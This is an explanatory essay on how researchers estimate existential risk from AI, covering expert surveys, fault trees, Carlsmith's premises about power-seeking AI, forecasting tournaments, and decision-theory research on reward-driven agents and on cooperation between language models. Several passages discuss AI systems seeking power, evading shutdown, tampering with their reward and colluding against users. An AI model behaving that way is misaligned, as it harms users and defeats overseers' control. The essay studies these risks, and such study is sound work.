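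Researchers can give a substantial probability to extinction and still be optimistic about AI overall. AI Impacts found in 2023 that most respondents thought HLMI more likely to turn out well than badly, and that nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Most researchers also worry more about other risks than about extinction. In the 2024 survey, 83% thought AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. In a different survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could write in any answer. These findings are compatible with high estimates of extinction risk, since a person can give a disaster a one-in-ten chance and still worry more about something that is already happening.

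### From the survey to the headline

According to Grace, the first AI Impacts survey was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017. Its abstract was about dates and did not mention extinction. Coverage of the 2023 results focused on the risk figure. Gizmodo's headline was "Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction". This presented a median of individual guesses as a joint statement and left out disempowerment. In September 2024 TIME included Grace in its list of the most influential people in AI.

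Before 2016, a journalist or politician who wanted to know whether ordinary AI researchers took the danger seriously had to rely on Müller and Bostrom's small poll or the views of a few famous people. After her surveys, people could no longer credibly claim that only outsiders worried. It is much harder to identify a law or government decision that depended on the surveys.

The 2024 results appeared in September 2026, during a public argument about whether AI companies should slow down. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, had just resigned with a warning about the danger, and the non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former employees of AI companies. One of them put the chance of human extinction at about a half. The Czech site SMARTmania noted that Palisade had found its interviewees through its own contacts, and cited the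 AI Impacts survey as the broader sample. The survey's 1,489 answers from published researchers are a much better guide to opinion in the field than interviews with twelve volunteers.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be falsifiable and that predictions of extinction can't be tested. Her objection applies to presenting 5% or 10% as a scientific estimate of the risk, but not to the finding that researchers give such answers, which anyone can check by surveying them again.

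The surveys give less support to any particular policy. The share of respondents who wanted more work on AI safety grew from 48% in 2016 to 72% in 2024. But when AI Impacts asked respondents in 2024 which global pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster, 34% slower and 29% the current pace. Opinion may have moved since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems.

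## Estimating the risk itself with models, arguments and tournaments

Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys gave a single probability of extinction and did not have to explain it. Other researchers have tried to expose the reasoning behind such estimates, either by splitting the risk into steps or by making forecasters defend their estimates to people who disagree.

### A fault tree for superintelligence

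Seth Baum, who runs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, received one of the smaller grants in FLI's 2015 programme. Revathi Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Seth Baum*, quotes him as saying, "Computers have never taken over the world and killed everyone before." Baum therefore had no records of past accidents, which risk analysts usually start from.

Baum and his colleague Anthony Barrett therefore used a fault tree, a diagram that engineers also use to study accidents in nuclear power plants. An analyst builds one from the top down:

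1. Write the disaster at the top.
2. Underneath, write the events or conditions that could directly produce it, and join them with a gate. An AND gate means that all of them are necessary, and an OR gate means that any one is enough.
3. Do the same for each of those conditions, until the lowest ones are simple enough to estimate or prevent.

Probabilities then combine from the bottom up. At an AND gate, the analyst multiplies the probability of each condition, given that the ones before it hold. At an OR gate with independent causes, the formula is

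P(at least one happens) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

For example, someone might build the first self-improving AI by copying a human brain. They would have to scan the brain, turn the scan into a digital model and run the model. If each step has a 50% chance of success, this route has a 12.5% chance. If programmers also have a 20% chance of building a self-improving AI with a new design, the chance that at least one route works is 1 − 0.875 × 0.8, or 30%.

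*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) lists six conditions that must all hold for a superintelligence to cause a global catastrophe. A superintelligence must be possible, people must build an AI that can improve itself into one, and they must fail to contain it. They must also fail to give it safe goals, it must not develop safe goals by itself, and nothing must deter it. The paper's diagram also shows where precautions could help. For instance, a review board might stop a dangerous project before it starts, and research on safe goals could make the fourth condition less likely to hold.

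Barrett and Baum put no probabilities on this tree because they thought that doing so rigorously would take much more research. In some places they did not know which gates to use. They listed four precautions to build into an AI before it starts improving itself, including safe goals, stable goals and openness to further training. Nobody knew whether one of these would be enough or whether a safe system needed all four, so they labelled the gate "AND/OR?". Better estimates of the individual precautions would not settle this question, and the answer can greatly change the estimated risk. If each precaution has a 30% chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance of overall failure is 0.3⁴, or under 1%, if one is enough, and 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, if all four are necessary.

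Large parts of the tree have no data, so analysts have to ask experts for numbers. In *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development Process*, Barrett and Baum (2017) suggest asking AI researchers which steps the tree should contain, and specialists in technological forecasting how long such steps usually take. They also warn that averaging the answers of people with different basic assumptions hides the disagreement.

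*Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) used the tree to compare the views of Bostrom and Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher who was less worried. Goertzel expected a machine with bad goals to reveal them before it became good at deception. He also thought that machines could learn human values much as they learn other complicated things, and that very advanced minds might come to share certain values. Baum and his co-authors turned each man's arguments into probabilities, then weighted the two probabilities on each point by how plausible they found each argument.

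| Condition | Bostrom's arguments | Goertzel's arguments | Weight on Bostrom | Weighted result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People fail to contain the AI | 60% | 50% | 10% | 51% |
| People fail to give it safe goals | 90% | 40% | 30% | 55% |
| It does not develop safe goals itself | 95% | 50% | 90% | 90.5% |
| All three | 51% | 10% | – | 25% |

Baum and colleagues gave several reasons not to treat the 25% as an estimate of the danger. They had set the other three conditions to 100%, which meant assuming that someone builds the machine and that nothing deters it. They had spent little effort on the inputs, some of which could be wrong by orders of magnitude. Bostrom and Goertzel might also both be mistaken. Baum and colleagues suspected that 25% was far too high, and thought the analysis more informative than its result.

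The method of averaging also matters. Giving both men equal weight on every condition produces 26%. A reader who thinks one of them is right about everything, but has no idea which, should instead average their totals of 51% and 10%, which gives 31%. The results differ because someone who is wrong about one condition is more likely to be wrong about the next.

The tree was more useful for thinking about precautions. Isolating an AI from the outside world makes it easier to contain, but may also prevent it from learning people's values through contact with them. If isolation lowered the first figure in the weighted column from 51% to 40% but raised the second from 55% to 75%, the total would rise from 25% to 27%, so the precaution would do slight harm. Nobody has measured either effect, and this remains a common difficulty. The workshop report *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds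 analyses of catastrophic AI risk hard to use for choosing between precautions or setting limits on acceptable risk.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Barrett and Baum's tree depends on a machine improving itself into a superintelligence. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to state the case for concern without that assumption. He also avoided treating AI systems as maximisers of a utility function, and his argument does not require one system to take over the world.

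Carlsmith considers AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, engineering, strategy or persuasion; they make plans and carry them out; and they understand the world well enough to see how gaining power over people would affect those plans. He compares losing control of such systems with a nuclear accident. Contamination is hard to clean up, but unlike an AI system that seeks power, it doesn't try to spread or to outwit the people cleaning it up.

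His argument has six premises, all with a deadline of 2070. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would never seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
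| 4. Some of those in use do seek power, causing damage of more than about $1 trillion | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until almost all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and called it "highly-unstable". In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. Adding ten percentage points to the probability of each of the first five premises changes the original 5% to 12%, and subtracting ten from each changes it to 1.8%. Few people could defend choosing 40% over 50% for premise 3, or the reverse, so the method cannot distinguish a risk of about 2% from one of 12%.

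Open Philanthropy invited outside reviewers, and *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* collects their comments and probability estimates. David Thorstad, the philosopher who later criticised Thornley's shutdown theorems, gave the lowest estimate, 0.00002%, or one in five million. Nate Soares of MIRI gave the highest, more than 77%. Most of the others were below 15%, though Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, gave 65%. The reviewers had all read the same report, so ignorance of its argument can't explain why the highest and lowest estimates differed by a factor of almost four million.

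With separate premises, readers can at least see where people disagree. Someone who expects companies to notice and fix bad behaviour before selling a product will give a low probability to premise 3 or 4, while someone who expects governments to regain control after a trillion-dollar disaster will doubt premise 5. The AI Impacts surveys could not reveal such differences, because two respondents who both answered 5% might have had opposite reasons.

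### Whether long chains make the answer too low

Soares objected to the format as well as the numbers. He was worried about a mistake that Yudkowsky had named the "multiple-stage fallacy". A writer can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps, because people are reluctant to give any single step a probability near 100%. Six steps at 80% each give a combined probability of 26%, and six at 50% give less than 2%.

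People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have already happened. By the time a reader reaches premise 5, misaligned systems have caused more than a trillion dollars of damage in the supposed future. In that future, people have already released dangerous systems, perhaps because competition was intense or because their tests did not work. The same causes would make it harder to stop the systems from taking over. A reader who judges premise 5 by today's conditions may therefore give it too low a probability. (The correction could also go the other way, since a disaster of that size might frighten governments into acting.)

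The estimate also depends on which outcome is broken into steps. Eli Lifland, another reviewer, complained that Carlsmith had asked how people might fail to avoid a catastrophe rather than how they might reach a world where one was very unlikely. If a safe outcome requires six things to go right, each with a probability of 90%, the chance that all six do is 53%, which leaves a 47% chance that at least one goes wrong. Listing what must go right for a safe outcome therefore tends to produce a higher risk estimate than listing what must go wrong for a catastrophe.

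Carlsmith replied in an online discussion, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. He accepted that multiple-stage fallacies were a concern, but pointed out that assessing a claim without breaking it into steps can hide how many things have to be true. The AI Impacts surveys support him, since the median probability of catastrophe doubled when the question mentioned loss of control.

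The six premises also leave out some of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, an omission that is easier to correct. The Alignment Newsletter podcast therefore describes Carlsmith's 5% as a lower bound. Barrett and Baum dealt with this problem by adding branches for "other" causes throughout their tree. But 5% is a lower bound on the total risk only if Carlsmith's six probabilities are not too high, and reviewers such as Thorstad argued that they were.

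The same argument can always be divided into different steps, and the choice of steps affects the risk estimate. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) follows Carlsmith closely, but adds the claim that some systems will know whether they are in training or in use. A sensible check is to estimate the risk directly, then from steps that lead to disaster, then from steps that lead to safety, and to look for the reason if the estimates differ. If they differ by a factor of ten, the argument does not yet support a specific number.

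### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to improve forecasts, wanted to find out whether people with opposite views would converge if they had months to argue and a reason to be accurate. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Of the 169 participants, 80 were superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-range questions. The other 89 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks or existential risk in general.

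The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then worked in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. In the third stage the institute merged these into mixed teams, and in the fourth each team read another team's arguments. Participants also forecast dozens of near-term events, which made it possible to check their accuracy later.

In 80,000 Hours' interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director explains that the tournament asked separately about extinction and about a "catastrophe" that kills at least 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction included any fall in the population below 5,000. The institute's summary, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, gives the totals for all causes.

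| Median probability by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.1% | 12% (AI experts) |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% (AI experts) |

The two groups' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differed by a factor of eight, and in four months of discussion neither group persuaded the other to change its estimate much. These figures are not comparable with Carlsmith's, because his also cover futures in which people survive but permanently lose power.

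The tournament could not reward accurate forecasts about 2100 in the usual way, because few of the participants will be alive then. For long-range questions, it instead rewarded them for predicting what other skilled participants would answer. This gives people a reason to take the questions seriously, and it works well if careful thinkers tend to end up near the truth. But if everyone shares an error, it also rewards participants for predicting that error.

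*The Extinction Tournament*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, the successor to the blog Slate Star Codex, considered incentives among other doubts about the tournament. Its author had earlier put the chance of extinction from AI at 33% and wanted to know whether he should lower it. Another doubt is that the experts who finished may not have been typical of their fields, since about half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

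Karger and his colleagues also found that the people most concerned about AI gave unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and that they overestimated other people's forecasts of extinction. This could mean that they felt freer to exaggerate when nobody could soon check their forecasts. But someone who expects AI to be safe until it becomes very powerful would honestly give the same pattern of answers.

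### Why the two camps disagreed

In April and May 2023 the institute ran a smaller project to find the source of the disagreement. It recruited 11 people who thought AI was very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were worried that it might. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. The two groups read each other's arguments, discussed them at length and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds.

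The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, leaving the two still more than a hundredfold apart.

The sceptics and the worried group both thought there was a chance of about 90% that AI would surpass humans by 2100. They also gave fairly similar chances that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group. They disagreed mostly about how soon such an outcome could happen. The sceptics expected change to be slow enough for people to respond, and thought that anyone predicting the end of humanity within decades needed very strong evidence. The worried group thought that creating something more capable than people was dangerous unless someone could show otherwise.

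Such a difference is hard to settle with evidence from the next few years. The most informative crux they found was whether, by 2030, independent testers would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the camps. With 22 participants, most of whom the institute had chosen for their strong views, the project can't show how a typical expert would respond. But it makes it hard to attribute the 2022 result to too little time or patience for the other side's arguments.

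### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

A single tournament becomes out of date quickly when AI is changing fast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presents the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year survey that began in 2025. The institute regularly puts new questions to more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

The ninth round, in May and June 2026, returned to catastrophic risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts for two futures: a "slow" one, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and a "rapid" one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. As before, a catastrophe means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, but now AI must be the direct cause.

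| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts thought the risk over the century would be five times as high if progress is rapid. In that case, the median expert also attributed about two thirds of all catastrophic risk to AI. These figures are fairly close to the 12% that AI experts gave in 2022, but the new panel is larger and includes a wider range of people, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether anyone has changed their mind.

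The superforecasters were more pessimistic than the experts about smaller disasters. Their median probability that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 was 70%, compared with 62% among the experts and 35% among the public. They also expected AGI slightly sooner. Assuming it arrives this century, their median date was 2047 and the experts' was 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

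Calculating a single figure for the risk requires knowing how likely each future is. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel what percentage of panellists would later choose "rapid" as the best description of progress by 2030. The average answer was 23%, which an early report wrongly described as the chance of rapid progress. The institute corrected its wording after a reader noticed the error in November 2025. Someone certain that exactly 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" should answer 23%, even if they see no chance that most of the panel will. Multiplying this 23% by the 10% in the table would therefore be a mistake.

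### Checking forecasts of something that has never happened

By 2025 many of the tournament's short-range questions had answers. The institute found that both the experts and the superforecasters had underestimated AI progress on tests of competition mathematics (MATH), general academic knowledge (MMLU) and understanding of long texts (QuALITY). The experts had also given only an 8.6% probability, and the superforecasters 2.3%, to an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened in July 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) repeats the finding about the three tests and suggests, from recent results, that the median expert on the new panel is again substantially underestimating progress.

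Fast progress on benchmarks is only limited evidence that the experts' higher estimate of extinction was also closer to the truth. It mainly supports Carlsmith's premise 1, that people will be able to build powerful systems. If that premise were certain, his original 5% would rise only to 8%. Fast progress could also leave less time to solve the problems behind premises 3 to 5. The panel's fivefold difference between slow and rapid progress suggests that experts think this matters a lot, but that difference is itself an untested forecast.

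The institute also found no relationship between participants' accuracy on the short-range questions and how worried they were about extinction. Accuracy from 2022 to 2025 is therefore no reason to prefer either the most worried forecasters or the least worried ones. The results do weaken the case for following the superforecasters on AI because of their past successes. They had earned their reputation mostly on questions about politics and economics, and they did worse than the experts on these AI questions.

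Low probabilities are hard to check even for ordinary events. To find out whether someone's "3%" should have been "0.4%", a researcher needs a hundred or more similar questions. Out of a hundred, about three should come true if 3% is right, and probably none if 0.4% is right. Researchers can't run this check on forecasts about a civilisation building its first superhuman AI, because they don't have a hundred independent cases.

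Waiting won't settle the disagreement either. The AI experts gave humanity a 97% chance of surviving to 2100, and the superforecasters gave it 99.6%. The ratio of the two is 1.03, so seventy-eight years of survival would shift the odds by only about 3% in the superforecasters' favour. Extinction would strongly favour the experts, but no one would be alive to use that evidence.

Researchers can score forecasts of less extreme events. They will know within decades whether AI has caused an event with 50 deaths, and sooner whether testers have found a system that can evade shutdown. Forecasters who predict such events well will deserve more trust about Carlsmith's premise 4. Researchers have no agreed smaller-scale test for premise 5, which concerns whether people could regain control after a disaster of the kind premise 4 describes.

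## Decision theory and AI in university philosophy since 2017

Estimates of the risk from AI depend partly on guesses about how very capable machines would choose their actions. In 2017 the philosophers Huw Price (a co-founder of CSER) and Yang Liu, both at Cambridge, and Stephan Hartmann, of the Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy at LMU Munich, began to bring AI researchers together with decision theorists, who study choice.

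### From Cambridge to Munich and Canberra

The first workshop took place at Trinity College, Cambridge, in July 2017. CSER ran it with the Munich centre and Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The workshop's programme, DECISION-AI's *Decision Theory & the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), gives the aim as applying expertise in decision theory to the "beneficial development of AI". The organisers hoped to build a community and identify useful research.

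Some of the ten speakers doubted that this would work. Ulrike Hahn of Birkbeck examined arguments that decision theory might have little relevance to the future of AI. R.A. Briggs of Stanford argued that causal and evidential decision theory (CDT and EDT) rarely disagree in realistic cases, and that one can often deal with those cases by describing the problem differently.

Ramana Kumar, who had led one of FLI's grants, was more hopeful. In joint work with Daniel Kokotajlo, he separated two questions: what the norms of rational choice are, and which decision procedures to install in machines, institutions and people. He thought CDT and EDT were clearly bad answers to the second question, whatever their merits as answers to the first.

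The second workshop, in Munich in July 2018, had a wider scope. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (2018), the organisers wanted to connect decision theory with quantum information theory, social network analysis and causal inference. Tom Everitt of DeepMind spoke about aligning the goals of learning systems, and Johannes Treutlein spoke about how Newcomb-like problems differ for humans and machines. A third meeting followed in Canberra in 2019, but Covid prevented a fourth in Beijing.

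Liu, Hartmann and Price (2021), in *Editorial to “Decision theory and the future of AI”*, described their task as partly "sociological", because somebody had to create the research community that AI would need. Their examples of important machine decisions were social media feeds and recommendations on sentencing and parole. LMU Munich's *Decision Theory and the Future of Artificial Intelligence* describes a joint project with Cambridge from 2020 to 2024. Hartmann and Jacob Stegenga made up the team, and a partnership between the two universities funded it. The project studied how to train machines to make rational decisions and make those decisions understandable to people. The description mentions risks from AI but doesn't single out catastrophic ones.

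The workshops also led to *Decision Theory and the Future of AI* (2021), a special issue of the philosophy journal *Synthese* with seven papers on five topics.

| Topic | Papers | What they ask |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb-like problems | 2 | How do such problems differ in their causes and payoffs? Whose decision theory governs a machine that works for rewards? |
| Causation | 2 | Is it useful to assume that causes come before effects? Can the probabilities in a causal model represent someone's beliefs? |
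| Rational preference | 1 | What does rationality require of people whose preferences are incomplete? |
| The nature of intelligence | 1 | Does intelligence require compressing data? |
| Safety of learning systems | 1 | When does a machine gain by tampering with its own reward? |

None of the seven abstracts mentions extinction or any other catastrophe. The paper on reward tampering, by Everitt, Marcus Hutter, Kumar and Victoria Krakovna, comes closest. It is about whether people could get arbitrarily capable learning systems to do what they want, and it describes designs that give a system no reason to alter its reward function or that function's inputs. If research on controlling very capable machines counts as research on catastrophic risk, one of the seven papers qualifies, and the paper on rewards in Newcomb-like problems could be a second because it includes advice on designing such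 machines.

### Whose decision theory governs a machine that works for rewards?

In *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, Oesterheld (2019) asked which decision theory would describe the behaviour of an "approval-directed" agent, rather than which one an AI should follow. He took the idea of such an agent from Paul Christiano. The agent chooses the action that it expects its overseer, a person or a program, to score most highly.

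Two calculations determine what the agent does, and each can follow either theory:

1. The overseer sees the agent's action a, and perhaps some evidence o about the world. It pays a reward R equal to its estimate of the utility U achieved. An EDT overseer uses E[U | a, o], and a CDT overseer uses E[U | do(a), o], which counts only what the action causes.
2. The agent picks the action with the highest expected reward. An EDT agent uses E[R | a], and a CDT agent uses E[R | do(a)].

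Suppose the agent faces Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 90% of the time, and the overseer eventually sees how much money the agent has won. The reward then equals the money, whichever theory the overseer holds. An EDT agent expects $900,000 from taking one box and $101,000 from taking both, so it takes one, while a CDT agent takes both.

If the overseer never sees the money and has to judge by the action alone, an EDT overseer gives 900,000 points for taking one box and 101,000 for taking both. Even a CDT agent then takes one box, because doing so causes a higher reward. A CDT overseer who thinks the closed box is as likely to be full as empty gives 500,000 points for one box and 501,000 for both, so even an EDT agent takes both.

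| What the overseer sees | Agent | EDT overseer | CDT overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The money | EDT | one box | one box |
| The money | CDT | both boxes | both boxes |
| Only the action | EDT | one box | both boxes |
| Only the action | CDT | one box | both boxes |

Oesterheld proved that the pattern holds generally. The agent's theory decides when the overseer's observations make the action irrelevant to its estimate of utility. The overseer's theory decides when the action makes the observations irrelevant. His proof relies on the fact that nobody can expect further evidence to move their estimate in a particular direction. For an EDT agent with an EDT overseer, for example,

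E[ E[U | a, o] | a ] = E[U | a]

so the agent maximises utility exactly as EDT recommends. When the overseer sees only the action, the reward depends on nothing else that is correlated with the agent's choice. E[R | do(a)] therefore equals E[R | a], and it makes no difference which of the two the agent uses.

Once the agent has acted, an overseer who believes in CDT will estimate its winnings the same way as one who believes in EDT. But if she bases the rewards on this estimate, without seeing the money, the agent will learn to take one box, which she considers a mistake. To make it choose correctly by her own standards, she has to give rewards that she believes are inaccurate.

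Designers who want the overseer's judgement to prevail should therefore have the overseer assign rewards before seeing the results. This makes the rewards less accurate, which may slow the agent's learning. If the overseer bases rewards on both the action and the results, designers have to make sure the overseer and the agent follow the same decision theory.

The human ratings and automatic tests that companies use to train language models roughly match these two kinds of reward, but applying the theorem to such models would be premature. Oesterheld considers a single decision by an agent that already understands its situation and is known to follow one of the two theories, and he leaves open what real learning methods do. Bell, Linsefors, Oesterheld and colleagues took up that question in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021). They studied methods that learn the value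 of each action, and noted that reinforcement learning research had largely ignored Newcomblike problems.

### Can people predict a choice while they are making it?

Liu and Price worked on an older puzzle about whether someone who is still choosing between red and white wine can believe there is a 70% chance she will pick the red. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi said she cannot, because deliberation "crowds out" prediction.

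If an agent can't assign probabilities to its own options, it can't do the calculation that some causal decision theorists rely on in the Death in Damascus case. A weaker version of this thesis, which Levi discusses in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, rules out only certainty, so the person choosing wine could be 70% sure of choosing the red but not 100% sure.

Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, attacks the stronger version, which forbids any probability at all. He has several objections:

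- Someone may give red wine a probability of one half in the afternoon. That probability would have to vanish when she starts to deliberate at dinner and return once she has decided, although the standard rule for learning from evidence permits neither change.
- While choosing, she can still judge that she is more likely to order red wine than red wine followed by port, and more likely to do that than to drink a shot of petrol.
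- Someone might form a view about what a certain agent will do, and then discover that he is that agent. It would be odd if the view disappeared at that moment.
- The gaps would spread. Suppose a man is choosing between Italy and Iraq for a holiday, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he picks Iraq. He couldn't assign any probability to her worrying. If he had a twin who always chose as he did, he couldn't assign one to the twin's choice either.

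The twin is in the same position as a copy in the prisoner's dilemma, so the thesis would also limit what an AI system could believe about its copies.

Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, answered that such gaps are common. In their example, Miss Marple was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it, but at lunch she found new evidence, which she is still thinking over. Reporting her confidence as 75% would be misleading, and she hasn't reached a new figure. Any real thinker needs time to update, so a theory that doesn't allow for gaps is unrealistic. On this view, deliberation is updating about what one will do.

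Their second argument concerns how people think about their own minds. Someone who asks herself whether she believes it will rain normally answers by considering the weather, not by studying herself. Liu and Price, following the philosopher Richard Moran, think the same holds for action. They imagine a guest at a bed and breakfast whose landlady asks whether he will have toast, and then whether he expects to order toast today. While he is still deciding, he can only treat the second question as a repeat of the first. His phone might predict the answer, but it isn't responsible for his decision, so it isn't part of the agent who decides.

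Liu and Price concede that the thesis is false on some meanings of its terms. For instance, a person could keep a record of her earlier probability and go on calling it her belief. They think much of the dispute is about words. James Joyce, a defender of CDT, rejects the thesis but agrees that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always bad reasoning. Liu and Price argue in *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* that Joyce accepts essentially the same principle under another name.

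The Marple example is a good reply to the complaint that gaps are intolerable in themselves. It is less convincing in the case of the diner, who seems to know throughout her deliberation that she won't drink petrol. Liu and Price could say that she isn't seriously deliberating about petrol, but then they need a way to tell which options an agent is seriously deliberating about.

The result for machines depends on their design. Liu and Price imagine a machine that decides where to move by tossing an internal coin, and can weigh evidence about the toss while the coin is in the air. A second machine has to unplug its own processor and toss that, so it can't think until the processor is back in place. An engineer could give an AI system a separate module that predicts its choices, as in the first design. Whether the module's output counts as the system's own belief then depends on Moran's idea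 of responsibility, which an engineer may not need.

The paper doesn't discuss AI risk, although its authors presented it at a Cambridge workshop partly funded by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

### Cooperation between similar AI systems

Exact copies and reliable predictors are mostly imaginary for people but ordinary for software, because a company can run thousands of copies of one program. Computer scientists have therefore taken up some of the same problems under the name "cooperative AI", the study of how AI systems could reach outcomes that are good for all of them. Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon, who led one of FLI's 2015 projects, set out foundations for the subject with Oesterheld in 2023.

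Real systems are seldom exact copies. Two companies' agents might know only that they gave the same answers on 95% of a set of tests. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested how language models use such information. They gave nine models a single prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. Each model answered ten times at each level.

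| Model | Response as the stated similarity rises |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Always defect at 0%, always cooperate at 100%, and reach full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Defects at every level |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperates most often (70% of the time) at a similarity of 80%, and never at 100% |
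| GPT-4o | Mixes both choices at every level |

When the question didn't mention similarity, every model except the old GPT-4o defected almost every time. The written reasoning suggests that the models that cooperated usually aimed for the best result for themselves and expected the other player to choose as they did. Their reasoning rarely showed concern for the players' total welfare.

Kundu and colleagues turned this reasoning into a new kind of equilibrium, a situation that no player wants to leave. In the usual version, a player who considers switching assumes that the other will stay put. Here the other player switches too, with probability b. Suppose that both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, and that a lone defector gets 3 while the other gets nothing. A cooperating player who switches to defection expects

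b × 1 + (1 − b) × 3 = 3 − 2b

If b is above one half, mutual cooperation is stable because switching to defection is worth less than 2. Mutual defection is unstable because switching to cooperation is worth 2b, which is more than 1. A causal decision theorist who regards the similarity as a mere correlation would still defect at any value of b. Kundu and colleagues offer the equilibrium as a description of how the models behave and don't claim to have settled whether it is rational.

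The results were more worrying when the models were told where the score supposedly came from. The researchers named ten sources, including exams, moral dilemmas and, as a control, random coin tosses and dice rolls. Of the five models in this part of the study, only DeepSeek and Gemma identified agreement between random sequences as meaningless, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score for those sequences was 100%. Anyone able to invent a score could exploit an agent this easy to persuade.

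The models also overestimated how similar they were. Their answers on a very hard exam agreed so rarely that they almost always defected when given the measured similarity score. When they instead judged similarity themselves from each other's answers and explanations, they reported high similarity and achieved about 62% of the possible gain from cooperation. Most of the models were small or inexpensive, so the most capable systems of 2026 may judge similarity more accurately. Kundu and colleagues add that cooperation between AI systems isn't always desirable, since similar agents could collude against their users.

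### How language models answer Newcomb's problem

In related work, researchers question language models directly about decision theory. In 2025 Oesterheld and others published a test with two kinds of question about Newcomb-like problems. Some measure skill by asking what CDT or EDT would recommend, and others ask what the model itself would do. More skilled models favoured EDT's answers. Kundu and colleagues report that Anthropic found the same trend when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026.

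The correlation between skill and a preference for EDT's answers over CDT's is strongest among Anthropic's models, at 0.97. Among OpenAI's models it is 0.55. Nobody knows the reason. The models may have learned from online discussions by people who dislike CDT, or the preference may be a side effect of training for other abilities. Better understanding of the particular problem doesn't seem to explain all of the correlation, because general skill still predicts a model's preference after researchers control for how well it understands that problem.

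EDT and functional decision theory (FDT) give the same answer to most of the questions, so these results don't show that the models prefer EDT to FDT. Emery Cooper reviewed the cases where Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT. Excluding questions with a confusing design, EDT and FDT recommend the same thing in 13 of the 17 cases. In one of the 13, a version of the smoking lesion, the model chose the equivalent of not smoking. FDT recommends smoking there, and so does EDT if one accepts the tickle defence.

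The confusing questions are also a problem for the test. In an example from *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, an AI assistant notices that a program will learn to act more in line with CDT than EDT, and the question is whether the assistant must warn the programmer. Opus 4.7 said no all four times. The test counts this answer as support for CDT, but someone who rejects CDT could also think that no warning is necessary.

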